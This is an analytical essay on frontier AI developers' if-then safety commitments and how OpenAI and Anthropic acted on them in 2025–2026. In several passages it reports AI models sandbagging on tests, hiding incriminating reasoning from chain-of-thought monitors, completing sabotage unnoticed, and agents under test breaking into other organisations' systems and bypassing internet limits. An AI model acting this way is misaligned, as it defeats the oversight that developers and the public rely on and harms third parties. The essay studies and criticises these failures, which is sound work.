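The assessment does show that at the end of 2025 developers had promised almost nothing about searching for unlisted dangers. Some may have been searching anyway, but outsiders can't hold a company to a search it never promised.

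### Test scores stand in for the hazard

A developer can't directly observe how much danger a model poses, so it relies on substitutes. For biological weapons, OpenAI starts from the hazard of a terrorist attack. It then describes a capability, giving meaningful help to a novice, that would make an attack more likely. It approximates that capability with automated tests covering five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release. Finally, it decides in advance what test score, now three steps removed from an attack, would suggest that a model may have the capability.

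Any of these steps can go wrong while the score stays reassuring. OpenAI may have overlooked a way of making the weapon, or its tests may leave out the hardest part of the work. Even if the model stays the same, attackers can become more skilled or find easier ways to draw out what it can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives ten of the twelve companies 10 percent or less for tracking such changes. A capable model might also sandbag, deliberately underperforming on the tests. Collman and colleagues point out that test results become most suspect after a dramatic leap in ability, when developers need them most.

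Trials with human volunteers test the hazard more directly, but the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it assessed had run such a trial on the flagship model it examined.

Collman and colleagues also find the substitution in the way companies write. They took several frameworks and inserted the words they thought were missing. They added "we believe" to Anthropic's description of its lower safety standard as appropriate for all its current models. They also changed Google DeepMind's description of measures for models that pose severe risks, so that it referred to models the company assesses to pose them.

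Developers can answer that they know their tests are imperfect. OpenAI calls its automated tests proxies, treats each result as a lower bound and says it judges by all the available evidence. It tests versions of its models that almost never refuse a request, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. It also checks the automated results with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attempts by human experts to misuse the model. Every safety system depends on substitutes to some extent, as when flood planners read a gauge because they can't observe the next decade's floods.

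A proxy is more worrying when it can settle the matter by itself, as OpenAI's rules allow when a model scores low. If a model stays below the set scores on the automated tests, the advisory group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. That is reasonable if the tests are easy and the testers have brought out everything the model can do. But OpenAI itself treats test results as lower bounds, so it can't be sure the testers have done this. It also has a commercial interest in not finding that a model has reached a threshold.

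### A model below the threshold counts as safe

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its "models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy with respect to the tracked risks. In the same revision of its framework, it dropped the levels "low" and "medium" because they had played no practical part in its work. That left two thresholds in each category, and the framework requires no safeguards specific to that risk below the lower one.

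Collman and colleagues object that a model may test below a threshold and still need the stronger protection. A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability. The test detects the capability four times out of five when it is there, and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls to

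(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2 percent. The test has been very useful. But suppose the developer tests for five such capabilities, each independent of the others, and finds none of them. The chance that the model has at least one is still about 10 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a danger that nobody has thought to test for, the total comes to about 15 percent, even though every score is below its threshold.

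Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate this kind of total. A developer would ask how likely it is that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous capability, would miss one in testing, or would be unable to protect against one. It would then estimate the risk left after all its safeguards, and stop if that risk outweighed the expected benefits. They accept that some of the numbers would be guesses, but reply that mature industries put numbers on their uncertainty anyway, and that NASA often publishes its estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic failure.

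The 5 percent is a problem because nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of a danger that nobody has thought of, and a company under commercial pressure could pick a figure that let it continue. The estimate might also give a false impression that the company had dealt with unknown dangers. Hudson associates quantitative risk assessment with the calculative stage, so adding up the total risk would not by itself make a developer proactive.

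Developers also act while a model is still below a threshold. OpenAI says that if a model appears likely to cross one, it will start work on safeguards before making any formal finding. The version of Anthropic's policy that Collman and colleagues reviewed required a case that the model was far enough from the threshold, and a compelling case that the threats the company wasn't evaluating posed no substantial risk. Anthropic had therefore promised to look beyond its list, and Collman and colleagues criticise it for not doing so convincingly, because it had left out persuasion.

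### More precision or less reliance on lists

The critics pull in two directions, and most of them do so within a single document.

| Critic | More precise triggers | More attention beyond the list |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Quantitative thresholds for Anthropic, and measurable ones for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | A panellist's complaint that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly |
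| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Numerical limits, such as a success rate below 1 percent for jailbreaks | A process for finding unknown risks |
| Collman and colleagues | Probabilities for each source of risk | An allowance for dangers nobody has thought of |
| Mengesha | Standardised if-then plans from many organisations | Triggers based on harm to society, and plans for when prevention fails |

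More precise triggers are more calculative in Hudson's sense, but they may still be worth having. An outsider can't check whether a company has kept a promise to prevent "severe" risks if nobody knows what counts as severe. Mengesha adds a reason from experiments on climate cooperation, in which players must together contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know where the threshold lies, they contribute too little, even if they would prefer to cooperate. Companies that disagree about where the danger begins may behave the same way.

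The two demands conflict if a company lists only what it can measure, because a stricter standard of measurement then shortens the list. Google DeepMind's recent revisions instead cover more hazards, but less exactly. Its older framework illustrated one threshold for automated AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, and SaferAI lowered the company's score for this and similar changes. The Future of Life Institute praised the company for extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use.

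A company could escape the conflict by attaching some duty to hazards it can't measure. Mengesha proposes something similar on a larger scale. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. Mengesha thinks the existing frameworks already use triggers effectively, and wants a longer list that more people write and that somebody is required to keep revising.

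The critics' own methods are also partly calculative. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on practices it can observe and document may lead it to undervalue safety culture. It also took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. A company could improve its marks from either by documenting more, even if it didn't look any harder for new dangers.

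### Waiting for a listed sign

Even if all four premises were true, the developer would not be calculative in Hudson's literal sense. Hudson's calculative organisation studies data on past events, whereas a capability threshold describes a future model and a harm that may not have happened yet. OpenAI's "net new" criterion excludes outcomes that people could already bring about without frontier AI, so a list based on past accidents would look very different. OpenAI also says that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

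Listing triggers doesn't make developers proactive, any more than risk assessment does. This argument is stronger if it concerns what the developer does after writing the list. A company that reacts to accidents waits until someone gets hurt, while a company with a trigger list might carry on as before until a model reaches a certain test score. It would react earlier, but it would still be reacting, and only to signs it had chosen in advance.

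Waiting for a listed sign can be sensible. Flood planners, for example, can wait for the sea to reach their trigger level if they have left enough time to build defences and keep watching for other signs. So the stronger criticism applies to a developer only if it fails to prepare before the sign appears or ignores signs that aren't on its list.

The evidence on preparation is fairly good for Anthropic, which built safeguards before it was sure it needed them. OpenAI has at least promised to start early. Developers look worse on unlisted signs. According to Collman and colleagues, their frameworks lack an assumption common in mature industries, that "we have probably missed something important". One of their examples is the petroleum industry, where Hudson developed his ladder. After an accident or near miss, investigators in that industry try to turn unknown risks into known ones. A few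 AI companies describe practices that could serve the same purpose and don't depend on a model reaching a threshold. Nvidia says it interviews its engineering teams about early warning signs and holds regular safety drills, and xAI says it may survey its employees about the developments they expect.

The if-then form does not stop developers from looking beyond their lists. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* also had triggers, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the beta called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a "dedicated workstream" to identify new ones. The 2025 version drops this promise to look for unknown hazards and adds one to study five named research categories. The new promise is more specific and easier to check, but it is also more calculative, and OpenAI could have kept the old one as well.

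## What developers did as triggers were reached or missed, 2025 to 2026

If defenders of if-then commitments are right, a developer should act while it is still unsure whether a model has reached a trigger, and should also respond to dangers that have no trigger. If the commitments are instead calculative rule-following, the developer should handle its listed hazards well and miss the others. Before May 2025 there was little evidence for either view, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet treated a model as dangerous enough to need its stronger safeguards.

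### Precaution without proof in 2025

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It had not established that the model met the company's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but said it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give novices the kind of help its threshold describes.

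Both companies had anticipated the trigger. Anthropic had published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards seven months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company described its preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology. It was strengthening its safeguards, testing more, working with outside experts and adding security controls. Both companies therefore had enough time to prepare, at least for a release.

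The two activations are good evidence that developers can choose caution when test results are inconclusive. Either company could have released its model with weaker protection while waiting for a clearer result.

But the calculative reading explains the activations nearly as well. Biological weapons had been on both companies' lists since 2023, and an organisation carefully following a good rule about a listed hazard would have done the same. The precaution was also a fairly small burden. Filters on dangerous questions cost money and annoy some users, but the company can still sell the model, and neither company announced a pause in training. Caution became a greater burden for OpenAI in 2026.

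### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

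In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. This was again a precaution, according to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety. On the evening of 6 August, while testing an unreleased model called Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it told the public the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new, stricter security requirements, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

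On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a longer list of delays in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other projects were waiting to move to more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, told reporters that people could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

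On 1 September, OpenAI formally found that Astra was Critical, and concluded that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model had scored 100 percent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those problems in training, so OpenAI built a newer set of 20, and Astra also did much better on these than the previous model. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found and exploited unknown flaws.

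OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company at first limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the limits also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

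Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is debatable. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new requirements. On a strict reading of the promise, all development of the model should have stopped on 7 August until OpenAI had a complete standard for the Critical level. OpenAI can answer that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that the safeguards existed by the time it did.

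The promise allows both interpretations because the duty depends on a finding the developer makes itself. A less scrupulous company could keep calling its evidence preliminary until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI's disclosure within a day makes this less of a worry here, although it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the finding.

The trigger doesn't seem to have left OpenAI enough time. The company had known since at least April 2025 that it would need a Critical standard, and it had another six months' warning from its first High model, but it still had to stop work in August to build controls. The pause made up for the missing buffer. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a developer willing to stop can set its trigger much closer to the danger. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to release in under four weeks. An outsider can't easily tell whether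 the remaining work was quick or the company defined "sufficient" partly by what it could finish in that time.

OpenAI also reported a warning sign that was not part of any listed threshold. Much of OpenAI's protection against misbehaviour depends on software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

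The April 2025 framework lists both abilities among its research categories, which OpenAI promises to study but which don't block a release. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating. It had reasons to release Astra, which did these things mostly when instructed to and, on other tests, stayed within its permissions more reliably than the previous model. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for prohibited cyber help, up from 59 percent, and OpenAI had further layers of protection to catch some of the rest. Still, the company had added monitoring as a safeguard for a Critical model while that model was becoming harder to monitor. If the framework had included a threshold for monitorability, OpenAI might have had to explain why this was acceptable before the release.

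Astra gives defenders of if-then commitments their best example so far. OpenAI listed a dangerous capability years before any of its models had it, and when one came close, the company delayed valuable work within a day. But the case also supports the calculative rule-following interpretation, because OpenAI stopped work over the listed capability but carried on after recording a decline in monitorability.

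### A danger in the testing itself

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

No listed trigger clearly covered the incident. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model at the High level for cybersecurity needed security controls during development and protection against misuse before release. It needed safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment". The framework made safeguards against severe harm during development a general requirement only at the Critical level. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and it was not involved in the incident.

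In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI treats testing as part of research and reserves "internal deployment" for practical work by employees, though one could argue that a large test counts too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, doesn't clearly cover such a test either. Its processes apply to released models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

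The harm also fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which would have kept the incident off the list, though according to the framework the company's other safety work covers smaller harms.

OpenAI had considered a similar problem, however. It required the misalignment safeguards because a model that escaped its technical limits could also weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. The failure was mainly in the scope of the requirement, which applied to large-scale internal use, while the problem arose in a test.

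OpenAI's monitoring had the same gap. The company had mainly monitored internal deployments and the frontier training runs it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it did not have them in place for the test.

This mistake is easy to make in dangerous-capability tests. Evaluators want to see everything a model can do, so they often remove its refusals and filters. The test may then run a capable model with fewer protections than any customer would encounter. If-then commitments rely on these tests to reveal dangerous capabilities, but developers had paid less attention to the risks of running them.

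KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases similar to OpenAI's at Anthropic, Meta and Google, whose models also broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations. Anthropic found three such intrusions when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had intentionally run those models without their normal cyber safeguards. Because this happened at four developers, it suggests a shared oversight more than one team's carelessness.

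OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then examined each type of work separately. It also wrote new rules, some of them if-then commitments. If a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest earlier model, all its reinforcement learning and tests with tools require monitoring. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

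When staff are in doubt, the half-hour rule favors caution more strongly than anything in the 2025 framework, because they must stop unless they can show that the alarm is false. The monitoring trigger is also easier to apply than a weapons threshold, because it requires comparing a new model with an existing one rather than estimating harm to the outside world.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current Preparedness Framework, and that it would revise the document to cover training and deployment together. The Free Press Journal reports that much of the framework dates from 2023, although OpenAI reorganised it in April 2025, dividing the old "model autonomy" category into three. Neither version clearly dealt with the danger of testing. OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a wider tightening and not solely a response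 to Hugging Face.

OpenAI found the gap, stopped the relevant work and extended its safeguards within weeks. Defenders can point out that adaptive plans always miss something, and that reviewing the plan after a surprise is part of the method. But OpenAI began its review only after an accident, which is reactive behaviour on Hudson's ladder, one stage below calculative. A proactive company would have asked beforehand what its tests could do to other people.

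OpenAI may also have changed who does this work. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) reports the company as saying that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The two accounts agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for particular subjects, but disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) adds, citing the Financial Times, that several senior people had recently left, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke.

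Hudson expects more advanced organisations to need fewer specialised safety staff, because the people who do the work have taken on responsibility for safety, so the reorganisation is not necessarily a step down the ladder. A staffing change alone can't show whether that had happened at OpenAI. The subjects OpenAI named are the three tracked categories in its framework. If each leader looks after one of these hazards, someone else has to look for unlisted ones. Jain may do so, but OpenAI's statement doesn't mention it.

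### Restraint in autumn 2026

Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work or models several times. The reasons varied more than the word "pause" suggests.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | A listed threshold that OpenAI could not rule out |
| Disclosed 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident and the possible Critical rating |
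| Reported 1 September | Anthropic: some training and new product features | Incidents during tests |
| September | OpenAI: training and other work with tools on its most capable models | Incidents |
| 28 September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about the model's behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new advanced models, and early training of the next one | Its leadership's judgement |

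Only the first of these followed from a listed threshold alone. Even in August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's approach in looser terms than its framework does. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A company that acts on such a feeling can respond to a danger that nobody has listed, but outsiders can't check whether it should have felt that way sooner.

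In mid-August, Anthropic initially said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. It also had no plans to release a stronger internal model, though a company can have many reasons for not releasing a research model.

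About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training. Product teams had stopped developing new features, and researchers from the early stage of training had moved to safeguards and security, along with around 150 product engineers. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineers began moving in April, three months before Anthropic announced the intrusions. Their move therefore seems to have started before the company knew about the accidents, which fits the anticipatory reading better than the training pause does.

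In September OpenAI again paused work after an incident. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to an agent that got past limits on its internet access during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press instead links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Neither report attributes the pause to a capability threshold.

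OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before release. KTVU reports that researchers at the company had voiced safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In November OpenAI said it holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Misalignment isn't a tracked category in the 2025 framework, although the framework calls for safeguards against it at higher levels of cyber capability. The decision therefore seems to have depended on how staff judged the model's conduct, perhaps against the stronger alignment requirements OpenAI introduced after July.

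OpenAI gave up a planned release after its researchers raised concerns. This is some of the best evidence that the company has a proactive culture, because Westrum's original question was what happens to people who bring bad news. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how often staff had raised similar concerns about models that OpenAI did release.

OpenAI's November account also describes how the company looks for failures before they cause harm. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, cross security boundaries or reach agents they should be isolated from. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Walker would recognise this as looking for ways the plan could fail. The search still concentrates on the kind of failure that OpenAI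 learned about in July, so it provides little evidence of whether the company is also looking for kinds it has not yet encountered.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced, without a trigger, that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It also moved early training of its next model from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the six-week delay a proactive step and said that no security or safety risk had caused it. Technical staff would spend the time on safety, security and alignment, and Anthropic would set up computing systems that better protect its models' weights.

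Amodei himself uses the word "proactive" here, though he may not have had Hudson in mind. The delay fits the description in Hudson's table, where a proactive organisation makes time and resources available for improvement even before an accident. But "before" is doubtful, because Anthropic's own models had already broken into three organisations. The delay is proactive about the next model's dangers but a late response to those of the previous models.

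In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases his case for slowing down on the overall pace of progress, which no capability test could capture. He thinks that AI is surpassing people in one field after another and that the trade-offs are becoming more acute. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. Semafor reports that Anthropic's February 2026 policy had replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses, which gave the company room to slow down, though the old policy would also have allowed a voluntary delay.

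In the same announcement, Anthropic introduced a fixed rule that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. The rule is meant to help prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Because it applies to every new model, no evaluator has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but harmless models are delayed as long as dangerous ones.

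The companies relied on written conditions more to end pauses than to begin them. OpenAI let each project resume once it met the new security requirements. Axios reports that each reassigned team at Anthropic had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work. Someone decided to stop because of an accident or a worry, and the organisation then wrote down the conditions for continuing. This seems sensible, because people can use judgement to respond to surprises, and written conditions make it harder for commercial pressure to end a pause early.

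Ad hoc slowdowns leave outsiders unable to predict when the next pause will come. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and cofounder of the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the slowdowns as a good first step in an interview with Fortune. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and thought that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. A company deserves some credit for pausing out of unease, but nobody can hold it to account if it feels no unease and carries on.

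### How much the four cases can bear

Most of this record comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose and how to describe it. Anthropic and OpenAI both had financial reasons to look responsible. Anthropic went public on 19 November, less than two weeks before it announced its delay, and OpenAI was preparing for its own stock market listing. But OpenAI also said that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and Amodei made a similar complaint. Neither company has published figures that would let an outsider compare those burdens with the risk it avoided.

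Developers can also disclose incidents late. According to KTVU, Google's model broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google reported the break-ins in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Other developers may have had incidents that nobody asked about, or may have acted carefully without announcing it, so four cases at the two companies that publish the most are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

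The cases aren't independent either. The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating came within a few weeks of each other, and OpenAI gave both as reasons for its August pause, so no one can say how much the listed threshold would have achieved without the incident. No one can observe how the same companies would have acted without frameworks, so their caution in 2025 might have come from the written commitments, the people who wrote them or fear of bad publicity.

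Even so, the record is enough to reject the simplest version of each reading. Before Astra's formal rating, these developers acted four times on doubts about biology and cyber capabilities, so listed triggers did not make them wait passively for proof. Yet committing in advance did not make them ready for harm during testing, although OpenAI had written more than a year earlier about models that escape containment. The record on outside involvement is thin. OpenAI planned for government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra, and Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, but checking a model is different from helping to choose which hazards count.

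The record isn't enough to place either company on the safety culture ladder. OpenAI's conduct alone looks reactive in its response to Hugging Face, calculative in its release of Astra and perhaps proactive in holding back the successor. This spread across levels is the kind of footprint Hudson describes. Evidence from before July 2026 would reveal more about OpenAI's culture than its later actions, particularly evidence of whether anyone there had warned that the tests themselves could hurt someone, and what their managers did about it.

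## Binding rules or judgement: the dispute over Anthropic's 2026 policy

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Karnofsky, who had done more than anyone to promote if-then commitments, argued for the change. In November 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not oblige the company to hold back its models. Defenders of the new policy think it lets the company plan more realistically for future dangers, while critics think it mainly leaves the company freer to do as it likes.

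### What Anthropic removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, that the commitment always had an exception, which broadened over time. In 2023 Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it might do so if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

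Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does this for four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel and far more destructive ones, opportunities for an AI system to commit high-stakes sabotage, and automating research. A model reaches the last threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

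The two lists are nearly the same at the lowest threshold, because Anthropic already has the ASL-3 safeguards and says it will keep or improve them. They differ more at higher thresholds. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a top-tier state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, monitor all its internal AI development, assess its models' alignment and publish the results for outside review. It could take all of these useful steps and still be unable to make the argument.

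Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it matches them. Both are still if-then commitments, but their conditions now depend on where competitors stand, and Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to judge this. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy.

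Anthropic now publishes two documents in place of the general promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals and their target dates. The Risk Report, published every three to six months, covers its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If the explanation depends heavily on the risk that other developers pose anyway, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review.

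Anthropic changed its list of hazards too. It added sabotage by AI systems, which has yet to cause a catastrophe, and this supports the claim that the new policy is forward-looking. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a reference to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals. About two months later, Anthropic's models began breaking into other organisations' systems during tests. Those intrusions fell far short of a catastrophe, so the old wording might not have covered them either, but the timing doesn't suggest that the company foresaw them.

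### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, began to push for the change the next month and led the work on version 3.0. He denies that a sudden loss of hope in regulation prompted the change. He thinks the old policy had design flaws and that a first attempt at a new kind of risk management was always likely to need drastic revision.

He says a long voluntary pause was never a main aim. He wanted the policies to make companies build safeguards urgently, to test practices that governments could later require, and to create more agreement about the risks. None of this required an unbreakable promise. He hoped the embarrassment of missing a publicly declared goal would be enough to make companies try to meet it.

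Karnofsky's best example of success is Anthropic's work on making its models resist jailbreaks. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners who sold the models elsewhere had to apply the same rules. He thinks a published goal got these people to cooperate when they would otherwise have prioritized other work.

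He considers the effect on security more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. He worries that this took effort away from many smaller, duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of threats. He helped write the policy's list of commitments, yet his worry is also the main complaint of the calculative reading, that companies focus on whatever is listed.

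The policy's next levels caused more trouble. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. The company would then have had to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought it couldn't do this in time without a pause that might last for years. The goal was so far out of reach that it stopped motivating people. Staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

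Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic should pause alone in those circumstances. He expects that some rivals would take advantage of a pause, which would help them recruit staff and raise money. He also doesn't expect a pause to prompt governments to act, because pausing while the test results were still ambiguous could look like a false alarm. He accepts that a lone pause might sometimes be right, but he isn't confident that anyone can describe the right circumstances in advance.

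More generally, he thinks a rigid promise helps only if its makers predicted the future well. If they didn't, it can stop a company from doing the right thing, or lead staff who find a requirement unreasonable to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and compares them to a runner trying for a personal best instead of a world record. He admits that the new goals may motivate people less than the threat of having to stop, and that the policy's text cannot force a company to write a good risk report.

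These reasons are strongest for the top levels, where the safeguards may be impossible for any single company to implement. They don't explain why Anthropic needed to drop the promise to pause at levels where it could meet the requirements. The company says it will maintain its ASL-3 safeguards, but, as Williams and Freund point out, it is unclear whether it would pause if it failed to. In a narrower revision, Anthropic could have kept the pause for achievable safeguards and admitted that it could make no credible promise about the rest.

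### The incentive not to declare a threshold reached

Karnofsky also thinks the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, which would badly hurt the company and, he thought, do little to benefit the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the line or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe the company made an unreasonable judgement, but he didn't want it to keep working under that pressure.

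Suppose, using invented numbers, that declaring a threshold reached costs a company 100 units in delays and new safeguards. If it wrongly says nothing, the mistake has a 20 percent chance of coming to light and costing it 400 units in lawsuits, lost customers and lost trust. The expected cost of silence is 0.2 × 400 = 80 units, so a company that considers only its own costs will stay silent. It will declare the threshold reached only if that chance is above 100/400, or 25 percent.

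Several changes would reverse the result.

| Change | Cost of declaring | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.2 × 400 = 80 | Silence |
| Safeguards become cheaper | 60 | 0.2 × 400 = 80 | Declare |
| Outside reviewers are likely to expose a mistake | 100 | 0.5 × 400 = 200 | Declare |
| Declaring leads only to a published report | 10 | 0.2 × 400 = 80 | Declare |

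Version 3.0 is closest to the last row. It makes honesty easier by removing most of the consequences that used to follow from admitting a model is dangerous. The public learns of the danger but doesn't necessarily get the safeguards. With cheaper safeguards or outside review, the public gets both the information and the safeguards.

The example also leaves out everyone else's losses. If the rest of the world would lose 40,000 units in a disaster, the company counts only the 400 it would lose itself. The incentive problem is therefore a good reason not to let a company decide alone whether its burdensome promise applies, but a weaker reason to drop the promise, because an outside judge would also solve the problem.

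Anthropic's actions roughly fit this account. In May 2025, when its ASL-3 safeguards were nearly ready, it applied them without proof that they were necessary. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold two weeks later.

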